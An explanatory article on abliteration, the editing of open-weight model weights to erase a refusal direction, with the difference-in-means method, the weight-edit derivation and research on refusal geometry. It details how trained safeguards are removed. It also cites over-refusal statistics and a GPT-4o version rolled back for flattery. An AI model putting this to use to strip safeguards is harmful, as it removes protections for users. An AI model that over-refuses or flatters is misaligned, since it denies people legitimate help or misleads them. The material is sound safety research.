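# Removing refusal behaviour from open-weight language models, and the content limits of hosted services

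## Open weights, trained refusals and the other layers of control

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a bomb. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and anyone who downloads a model can alter it. Since 2023, researchers and hobbyists have found steadily cheaper ways to alter a model so that it stops refusing. The best known is abliteration, which edits the model's internal numbers directly. Thousands of models edited this way are free to download, and some companies sell online access to them while still blocking certain kinds of content.

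### Model weights and access

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has about 117 billion of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they take up about 61 gibibytes, and the model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A smaller version needs as little as 16 gigabytes. A person who has the weights can run the model offline with freely available software.

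The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places models on a scale according to how much their developers release. The most closed models can be used only inside the company. Others are available through an app or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests), and users can sometimes fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on their own examples. Open-weight models are more open, because anyone can download their weights. Models whose developers also publish the training data and code are more open still. Much of what the press calls open source is only open-weight. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with restrictive licences and without the training code.

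A person can send a question to the developer's own service, which processes it on the developer's machines and returns only an answer. They can also download an open-weight model and run it at home. Or they can use a third-party host, a company that has downloaded an open-weight model, runs it on its own machines and sells access. To the customer this looks much like the developer's service, but the developer has no part in it.

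A developer that runs its own service can withdraw a faulty version of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI had no way to recall. A developer also can't monitor what people do with a downloaded model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists some substitutes, including hidden fingerprints that help trace a modified copy to its source and patterns of abuse on comparable paid services, but these only partly make up for the lack of direct monitoring.

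How much this matters depends on what the models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put the lag at only several months.

### Teaching a model to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage it has no settled habit of refusing requests. Developers add the habit afterwards, typically in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce written refusals to harmful requests. In preference training, people or other models compare or rate the model's answers, and developers train it further to favour the kinds of answers that scored well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, describe the common version, reinforcement learning from human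 feedback, as well established, but warn that the human ratings can be inconsistent or systematically flawed.

Developers use different methods to train models to refuse. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three models to refuse by three different methods and found that the method, and not just the training data, changed how the model computes a refusal.

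Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective of refusal training as a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum \ell(x_h, y_r) + (1-\alpha) \sum \ell(x_b, y_a)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request and $y_r$ its refusal, while $x_b$ is a harmless request and $y_a$ a helpful answer. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model is from producing the wanted response, and training reduces the total. The weight of refusing relative to answering is set by $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1. The problem is that the first term contains no information about which part of a harmful request called for the refusal.

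In one example from Xue and colleagues, a user asks for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. Training ties the refusal to the whole sentence, including the mention of a filing cabinet. The researchers call these harmless parts of a request refusal triggers. To test the idea, they removed the harmful intent from the training requests, leaving questions such as how to get documents out of a filing cabinet legally. A Llama 3 model whose original refusal behaviour had already been removed refused 3.6% of these questions. After new training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples were given four-fifths of the weight in training, the model still refused 71% of the questions, and 45% after the researchers reworded them until little of the original wording remained.

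In a further experiment, the model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, although its training had included some 22,000 general harmless examples. When the researchers replaced those with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers, the refusal rate fell to 1%. The model also became a little easier to misuse, with the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark rising from 1.4% to about 8%.

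Refusing a harmless or legitimate request is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which programmers ask when a program written in Python has frozen. The question contains the word "kill" and what looks like the name of an animal.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models, mostly older ones such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound risky, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of prompts. This over-refusal rate had almost no correlation (−0.03) with compliance with harmful requests. A small Qwen model refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, had the highest over-refusal rate and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the toxic prompts. Pushing a single model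 harder towards refusal makes it refuse more harmless requests, as the filing-cabinet experiment shows, but between models the quality of the training seems to matter far more than how strict it is.

Percentages like these depend on who or what classifies the answers, because many answers partly refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) measured how well automatic judges agreed with human annotators on harmless prompts, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The paper's own judge for harmless prompts scored 0.81, a widely used classifier scored 0.60, and the paper's judge for harmful prompts scored only 0.48.

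Developers have also begun to move away from all-or-nothing refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which scores the model's answer instead of the user's request. It penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards help that stays within the limits, so a model can give part of an answer where it would once have refused.

### Three layers of control

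Trained refusals are part of a model's weights. A company that runs the model as a service can add two more layers of control. The first is a serving filter, separate software that checks the request before it reaches the model, the answer before it reaches the user, or both. The filter is often a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. The second layer is account rules, which apply to the customer rather than the text and include terms of use, identity checks, logs, and the suspension of customers who break the terms. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of layering as defence in depth, since one layer may catch what another misses.

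Suppose a programmer sends the question about the Python process to a model developer's own service. The programmer has an account and has accepted the service's terms. The service may log the question, and a filter may check it. The model then answers or, if its refusal training was clumsy, declines. An over-cautious filter or an over-cautious model can leave the programmer without an answer, but editing the weights would fix only the model.

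An open-weight model running on a third-party host keeps its trained refusals unless the host has removed them. The developer's filters are not included with the weights, so the host decides which other controls to apply. OpenAI says that businesses deploying gpt-oss may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products.

When the programmer runs the model on their own laptop, only the trained refusals remain. There is no account, no log on anyone else's machine, and no filter unless the programmer installs one. The licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot see when the programmer breaches it.

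| Layer | Developer's service | Third-party host | Downloaded copy | Can the holder of the weights remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Active | Active unless the host edits the model | Active until the user edits the model | Yes, by altering the weights |
| Serving filters | The developer's | The host's, if it runs any | None unless the user adds one | Yes, by not running them |
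| Account rules | The developer's | The host's | None, apart from licence terms | Nothing to remove on a private machine |

Of these layers, only the trained refusals take any technique to remove. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, and identity checks and monitoring work only where somebody controls the service. When a third party hosts the model, the host holds the weights, and its customers can switch off a layer only if the host lets them. A company can therefore remove a model's trained refusals, sell access to it, and still refuse some content because it keeps the filter and the user accounts.

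### From fine-tuning to automated tools

Early methods for removing refusals used fine-tuning, as the original refusal training had. In 2023 several research groups weakened chat models' refusals by fine-tuning the models on examples of compliance, and Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning could have a similar effect even when that was not the aim. Deliberately removing refusals this way required a training run and a set of harmful answers to train on.

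Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that directly editing a model's weights, along one direction in its internal activity, could nearly eliminate refusal. Practitioners called this kind of editing abliteration, a blend of "ablation" (the removal of a part) and "obliteration". The term has since broadened, and Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, applies it to a family of weight edits that includes a newer method with no refusal direction.

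For a while, the work still required someone who understood a language model's internals. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the supply of such models, that changed in November 2025, when an open-source tool reduced the job to a single typed command. People published about 89 newly edited models a month in the 22 months before the change, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool accounted for a little over half of the later models. People made the other roughly 150 a month by other means, well above the old rate, so automation was evidently not the only cause of the growth.

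Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 in 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. 10a Labs included models edited by any method, including fine-tuning, and counted originals separately from copies. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged versions compressed to run on ordinary hardware. These totals are approximate because an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. They also count website entries, which may duplicate one another, and don't measure how many people run the models. The copies make the supply hard to withdraw. One account responsible for 936 of them later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that the models persist in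 copies elsewhere.

### Projection and the residual stream

Abliteration in its original form is a piece of geometry. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow: two numbers give an arrow on a page, three an arrow in a room, and the arithmetic is the same for thousands. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b} = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n$$

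A unit vector, written with a hat, has length 1 and serves only to mark a direction. The dot product $\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ measures how far the vector $\mathbf{x}$ extends along the direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and it is zero when the two are at right angles. Multiplying $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ by that number gives the projection of $\mathbf{x}$ onto $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that lies along that direction. Subtracting the projection leaves a vector with nothing along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$:

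$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

If $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $\mathbf{x} = (2,\ 1)$, their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the projection of $\mathbf{x}$ onto $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is (1.2, 1.6) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of the remainder with $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

The vectors that matter here are inside the transformer, the design on which most current language models rest. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which in gpt-oss has 2,880 entries. That vector passes through a stack of layers, 36 of them in the larger gpt-oss model. No layer replaces it. Each computes something from it and adds the result, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some details, Arditi and colleagues write what happens at layer $l$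 to the token in position $i$ as

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention part, Attn, uses the vectors of this token and all earlier ones. The MLP, a small network within the layer, processes one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

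Every step is an addition, so the stream at any point equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Its dot product with a direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the sum of those pieces' dot products with $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. If no piece has a component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, neither does the stream.

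## How a refusal direction is found and removed

In an April 2024 preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues describe searching for a "refusal circuit", the particular neurons and attention heads that produce a refusal. They found the rough outlines of one but learned little from it, so they turned to a simpler hypothesis, that many different harmful requests produce one common signal in the residual stream and the model refuses when that signal is present. If so, erasing the signal should stop the model refusing, and injecting it should make the model refuse requests it would normally answer. Their full paper tests both predictions on 13 chat models.

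### Averaging and subtracting

An activation is the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer. The researchers gave each model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began its reply. They then averaged the activations within each set. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the harmful average and $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ the harmless average, both from the same layer and token position, then

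$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu} - \boldsymbol{\nu}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}} = \frac{\mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert}$$

Here $\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert$ is the length of $\mathbf{r}$, and dividing by it leaves a unit vector. Statisticians call $\mathbf{r}$ a difference in means.

A request about fraud and a request about explosives produce quite different activations. Averaging over many such requests evens out the differences between topics and leaves what the requests have in common. The subtraction then cancels what harmful and harmless requests share, such as being instructions in English.

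In an imaginary model whose residual stream has only three entries, activations average (4, 1, 6) for harmful requests and (1, 1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is $\mathbf{r}$ = (3, 0, 4), which has length $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$, so $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The middle entry is zero because the two averages are the same there.

In 2023 EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a mathematical argument for subtracting averages rather than, say, training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. People supply the labels "harmful" and "harmless", and the model may rely on a related concept that matches those labels only roughly. Suppose the best linear readout of the model's concept is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with weights $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, and predicts the human labels at least a little better than a constant guess would. Then $\boldsymbol{\beta}\cdot\mathbf{r}$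 must be greater than zero. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ to an activation will therefore always move the readout towards "harmful", even though nobody knows $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, and no other direction guarantees a larger shift in the worst case. In a later post, EleutherAI showed that a similar result holds for erasing a concept. These results concern a linear readout, so only an experiment can show whether the model actually starts or stops refusing.

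The calculation gives a different $\mathbf{r}$ for every layer and token position, so the researchers had to pick one. They tested the candidates on a separate set of requests and kept the one whose removal reduced refusals most, provided that adding it caused refusals and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless requests.

### Removing the direction

Arditi and colleagues remove the direction by directional ablation, which subtracts from each activation $\mathbf{h}$ its projection onto $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and leaves $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. Suppose a harmful request gives the three-entry model the activation (5, 2, 10). Its dot product with $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is 3 + 0 + 8 = 11, and $11\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is (6.6, 0, 8.8). Subtracting that leaves (−1.6, 2, 1.2). The component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is now −0.96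 + 0.96 = 0, and the middle entry is unchanged.

The researchers did this at every layer and for every token, because otherwise a later layer could add the component back. The procedure is the same for every request, so harmless requests lose their component too. In the example, the harmless average (1, 1, 2) has a component of 2.2 along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, against 7.2 for the harmful average, and ablation sets both to zero. Ablation therefore gives every activation a value that may be unusual for either kind of request, rather than turning a harmful request's activation into a typical harmless one. This is one reason to check what else changes.

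### Adding the direction

The converse test starts from harmless requests. At the layer where they had measured $\mathbf{r}$, the researchers added it to the activation at full length:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r}$$

In the toy model, this turns the harmless average, (1, 1, 2), into the harmful one, (4, 1, 6). It caused real models to refuse ordinary requests. The preview post, which used a slight variant of the same test, gives examples from Gemma 7B, a small Google model. The model refused to list five books about machine learning, saying the subject could be misused, and when asked why gamification matters in education, it warned that gamification was harmful.

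Joad, Hawasly and colleagues ran a similar test on three models in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). They used benign requests, half of which the unmodified models refused. Adding one safety-related refusal direction raised the refusal rate to 97–100%.

Each of the two tests addresses a weakness in the other. If a model stops refusing after researchers remove the direction, refusal may depend on that direction, or the removal may have damaged the model generally. General damage would not explain why adding the same direction causes refusals. If a model refuses when researchers add the direction, any large disturbance might have had that effect, or the model might normally refuse by some other route. Neither explanation predicts that removing the direction would stop ordinary refusals. The averages alone could not show whether the direction affects refusal, because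 two sets of requests can differ in many ways that don't affect the model's behaviour.

Removing a random direction is a useful control for testing whether ablation stops a behaviour simply by damaging the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes this control for a behaviour other than refusal. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 answers in one run and 44 out of 50 in another, but the behaviour remained. Removing the direction associated with the behaviour eliminated most of it.

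Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their worked example of how strong a causal claim such experiments support. They argue that if activations predict refusal, a researcher may conclude that the activations contain information about it. If changing the activations changes refusal, the researcher may conclude that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result establishes that the direction is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. Joad and colleagues, who use the same two equations, are even more cautious, describing their interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not as proof that it mediates refusal.

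The way the researchers chose the direction also slightly weakens the second test. In the full paper, they kept only candidates that could induce refusal, so it is less surprising that the chosen direction induced refusal on new requests. The preview post provides better evidence because there they chose the direction only for its effect when removed, and adding it still made models refuse harmless requests.

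### From a running intervention to a permanent edit

Ablation at run time requires software that modifies the model's activations after every layer. Arditi and colleagues showed that editing the weights gives the same result without any modification at run time.

A component such as an attention block writes to the residual stream by multiplying a list of internal numbers, $\mathbf{z}$, by a weight matrix $W$ and adding the product $W\mathbf{z}$ to the stream. Let $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top$ be $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ laid out as a row. Then $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{v}$ is the dot product $\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{v}$, and the square matrix $\hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top$ turns any vector $\mathbf{v}$ into its projection onto $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. Ablating what the component writes gives

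$$W\mathbf{z} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W\mathbf{z} = \big(W - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W\big)\mathbf{z} = W'\mathbf{z}$$

The matrix $W' = W - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W$ does not depend on $\mathbf{z}$, or therefore on what the user asked, so calculating it once replaces an intervention on every token. Each column of $W$ is a vector that the component can add to the stream, and the edit removes that column's part along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. In the toy model, the same arithmetic as before turns a column of (5, 2, 10) into (−1.6, 2, 1.2).

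It remains to show that the edited model and the ablated model agree all the way through. Suppose that at some point both have the same stream $\mathbf{x}$, and that $\mathbf{x}$ has no component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. The next component receives the same input in both models, so it computes the same $\mathbf{z}$. In the unedited model, it adds $W\mathbf{z}$ and the software then ablates the sum:

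$$(\mathbf{x} + W\mathbf{z}) - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top(\mathbf{x} + W\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{x} + W'\mathbf{z}$$

The term $\hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}$ vanishes because $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x} = 0$. The right-hand side is exactly what the edited model computes unaided. The two streams therefore match after this write as well, and the new stream again has nothing along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, since

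$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W' = \hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W = 0$$

because a unit vector's dot product with itself is 1. The same step then applies to the next component, and so on to the last layer. The starting point is the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's first vector. Editing that matrix in the same way means that the stream begins with no component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$.

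The argument works only if the edit covers everything that writes to the stream. A single unedited matrix could put the component along the refusal direction back, and later layers could then read it. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counts $2l + 1$ writes before the input of layer $l$, numbering the layers from zero: one from the embedding, and one each from the attention and MLP parts of every earlier layer. By that count, the larger gpt-oss model, which has 36 layers, writes to each token's stream 73 times. Some parts of a model also add a constant vector, which needs the same subtraction. The output of each matrix must also go straight into the stream, since any processing in between could reintroduce the component.

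The edited model can write to every direction in the residual stream except the refusal direction. It has the same file size and format as the original and runs at the same speed on the same software, so people can share it as easily as any other model.

### Results on 13 models

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested removal on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten categories, including malware, fraud, harassment and disinformation. They compared each model's answers with and without ablation.

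The answers were scored in two ways. The refusal score is the share of answers that contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labels safe. Ablation sharply reduced both scores. For Llama 3 8B, the refusal score fell from 95% to 1% and the safety score from 97% to 15%.

The gap between 1% and 15% arises because some answers avoided the stock phrases but contained nothing that the classifier flagged as unsafe. An answer that doesn't refuse therefore doesn't always give harmful help. The safety score also doesn't measure whether an answer's instructions would work, because Llama Guard 2 only checks whether the answer looks unsafe.

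The paper also tests the permanent edit on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The effect there depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with about 80% of requests when it had no system prompt, but with only about 23% when it had Meta's default prompt, which included an instruction to avoid harmful content. An edited model can still follow instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models.

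The edited models scored close to the originals on tests of factual knowledge, school science and school mathematics, but consistently lower on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. In the largest model of each family, the TruthfulQA score fell by about 1 to 3.5 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this benchmark includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models often refuse to discuss. The drop might therefore reflect the loss of refusals more than a loss of knowledge, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

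Arditi and colleagues present their work as proof that such a direction exists in these models, and they don't claim to have found the best way to extract it. They also don't explain how a model computes the signal from a request, or how later layers turn it into a refusal. Their tests on 13 models could not show that the result would hold for larger models or for ones trained differently. Some later work extends the result. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), ablating each model's own refusal direction doubled its vulnerability to plainly worded harmful requests in all twelve models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) transferred a transformer's refusal direction to Falcon-Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, and found that it controlled refusal there too.

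### What else the average difference may contain

The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of removing or adding the direction. The preview post makes no claim about what the direction represents, and says it could stand for "harm", "danger", or something a person couldn't put into words.

The doubt comes from how the direction was calculated. The model usually refused the harmful requests in the experiment and usually answered the harmless ones, so the two sets differed both in how harmful they were and in how the model was about to respond. A difference in means picks up both. Suppose that in the toy model the first entry recorded how harmful a request was, and the third recorded whether the model was about to refuse. Then $\mathbf{r}$ = (3, 0, 4) would mix the two, and ablation would disturb the model's record of harm along with its tendency to refuse.

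Arditi and colleagues found some evidence of such a mixture. In base models, which have had no chat or safety training, the same direction already separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Since these models do not consistently refuse, the direction there probably reflects something about the request. Safety training may then have linked refusal to this existing signal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in three Llama and Qwen models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last of the few formatting tokens that chat software adds after it. To tell which property the activations reflected, they used harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. Activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by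 whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the formatting tokens grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse.

The researchers then compared the two directions. They took harmless requests, such as one about killing the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The normal answer is no. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at no. This suggests that the two directions represent different things.

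Arditi and colleagues took their measurements after the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates, so their direction may mix refusal with harmfulness less than one would expect from their choice of requests. Choosing the requests differently can reduce this mixing further. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses only harmful requests, and subtracts the average for those the model answers from the average for those it refuses. Harmful content is present in both averages, so it largely cancels.

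*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) notes that the standard calculation targets refusal in general, whether or not the refusal was justified. Removing the direction can therefore stop a model from refusing both the question about killing a Python process and a request for malware. A single vector may not account for all refusals. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, and *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the direction in one Gemma model into parts that produce different styles of refusal.

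### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the older way of removing trained refusals, also changes the weights. Prompt-based circumvention, often called jailbreaking, means wording a request so that the model answers it, without changing the weights. The methods differ in what they change, how long the change lasts, and what access they require.

| Method | What it changes | How long the change lasts | Access needed |
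|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based circumvention | The text that the model receives | While that text remains in the conversation | Any way of sending the model text |
| Ablation at run time | Activations, as the model runs | Until the operator stops intervening | Control of the running model |
| Direct weight edit | One direction in every matrix that writes to the residual stream | Until someone alters that copy again | The weights |
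| Fine-tuning | Potentially any weight | Until someone alters that copy again | The weights, or a service that offers fine-tuning |

Prompts can also reduce the internal signal that ablation removes. Arditi and colleagues studied a string of text that made a small Qwen model comply with harmful requests when added after them. The string reduced the activation's component along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. The attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the added string. This result covers one string and one model, and other prompts work differently. *HARC* (2026) compares three well-known techniques and finds that one lowers only the refusal signal, another lowers the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal rises, and the third lowers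 both.

In all three cases the effect is temporary, because the model's weights are unchanged and the next conversation begins with the trained refusals in place. *HARC* also reports that the model's recognition of harm returns while it writes its answer, strongly for two of the techniques and moderately for the third.

Fine-tuning lasts as long as a direct edit but is much less targeted, because training adjusts weights in whatever way brings the model closer to the desired answers and isn't confined to one direction. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared fine-tuning with abliteration, the direct edit, on a Qwen model and a Llama model. They also tested a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for harmful answers it writes itself. All three methods brought the models close to the maximum score for harmful compliance, but their side effects were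 quite different. On an easy science test, the Llama model scored 73.9 before any change, 74.2 after abliteration and 42.4 after fine-tuning on harmful answers. On a test of everyday reasoning, the Qwen model scored 65.7 before any change, 65.3 after abliteration and 57.4 after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning did little damage to Qwen and somewhat more to Llama. These figures come from particular training runs on small sets of examples, and a more careful fine-tuning recipe might do less damage.

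Kabir and Tiganj also asked the altered models to reflect on safety standards before answering. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful, this lowered the reinforcement-trained Qwen model's score from 5.0 to 1.0, but the fine-tuned one's only from 4.8 to 4.1. The fine-tuned Llama model's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly further than the reinforcement-trained one's, which doesn't support their conclusion that fine-tuned models barely respond to such a reminder. The abliterated models also became less harmful, Qwen moderately and Llama more so.

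The methods also differ in how well a model can still recognise harmful requests. After fine-tuning, both models became much worse at judging whether a request broke safety policy. Zhao and colleagues measured activations instead of asking the model, and found that fine-tuning barely changed the internal signal for harmfulness. The information may therefore remain in a model even when its judgements no longer reflect it. After abliteration, the Qwen model's judgements got somewhat worse, while the Llama model's stayed close to the original's. The abliterated Llama model would still classify a request as one a safe assistant should refuse, but would answer the same request when a user made it.

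## Whether refusal lies in one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues subtracted one average activation from another to find a direction that controls refusal in 13 models. This method always gives exactly one direction, so it could not show whether other directions also control refusal. Later researchers have looked for more directions, questioned whether the component along a direction should be set to zero, and distinguished recognising harm from deciding to refuse.

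### The competing accounts

The simplest account is that refusal depends on only one direction. If so, a direction at right angles to it should have no effect on refusal, and averages over different kinds of refused requests should all point the same way.

Other researchers think that many directions control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) describes these directions as a cone. For example, if "east" and "north" both produce refusal, and so does every heading between them, those headings form a two-dimensional cone. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) describes a region of activations that takes several similar directions to cover. If either description is right, removing more directions should remove more refusals.

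*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) keeps the single direction but changes its zero point. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. If refusal works like this, a component of zero along the refusal direction need not mean "no refusal", and setting it to zero may be the wrong edit.

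Zhao and colleagues hold that separate directions represent the harmfulness of a request and the model's refusal of it, so it should be possible to change either one without changing the other.

| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Directions at right angles to it don't affect refusal | A perpendicular direction that controls refusal |
| A cone or bundle of directions | Removing more of them removes more refusals | Extra directions that add nothing to the first |
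| A direction with an offset | Moving the component to its usual harmless value works better than moving it to zero | No difference, even where the harmless value is far from zero |
| Separate harmfulness and refusal | Either can change without the other | Changes to one that always change the other |

Some of these accounts are compatible. A model could have several refusal directions, each with its own offset, without any of them representing harm.

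To test whether refusal lies in one direction or several, researchers have to intervene in the model, because a direction can often predict refusal without helping to cause it. Suppose two entries in a model's residual stream both equal 5 for every request it refuses and 0 for every other request, but the later layers use only the first entry. Either entry predicts refusal perfectly, but only erasing the first stops the refusals. Such false leads are easy to find in real models. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, a November 2026 study of Google's Gemma-2-9B, separated ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary ones in a stream with 3,584 entries. A perfect dividing line always exists with so few points in so many dimensions, so the researchers drew no conclusion from finding one and relied on interventions instead.

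### Cones, and what independence requires

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to find a direction. They started from a random vector and adjusted it towards three goals. Removing the direction should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should barely change the model's answers to harmless requests.

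The optimised directions removed refusals about as well as the difference in means, with less damage to the model. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, before any change, 52.8 after ablating the difference in means, and 56.7 after ablating the optimised direction. Part of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on this test may therefore come from other things mixed into the difference in means, rather than from the loss of refusals.

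The researchers then searched for whole cones. An $N$-dimensional cone is the set

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1 + \lambda_2\mathbf{b}_2 + \dots + \lambda_N\mathbf{b}_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

without the zero vector, where the $\mathbf{b}_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The coefficients $\lambda_i$ can't be negative, because the reverse of a refusal direction makes refusal less likely. The team drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, although more of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions rose. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their streams have more room: 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model against 1,536 in the smallest.

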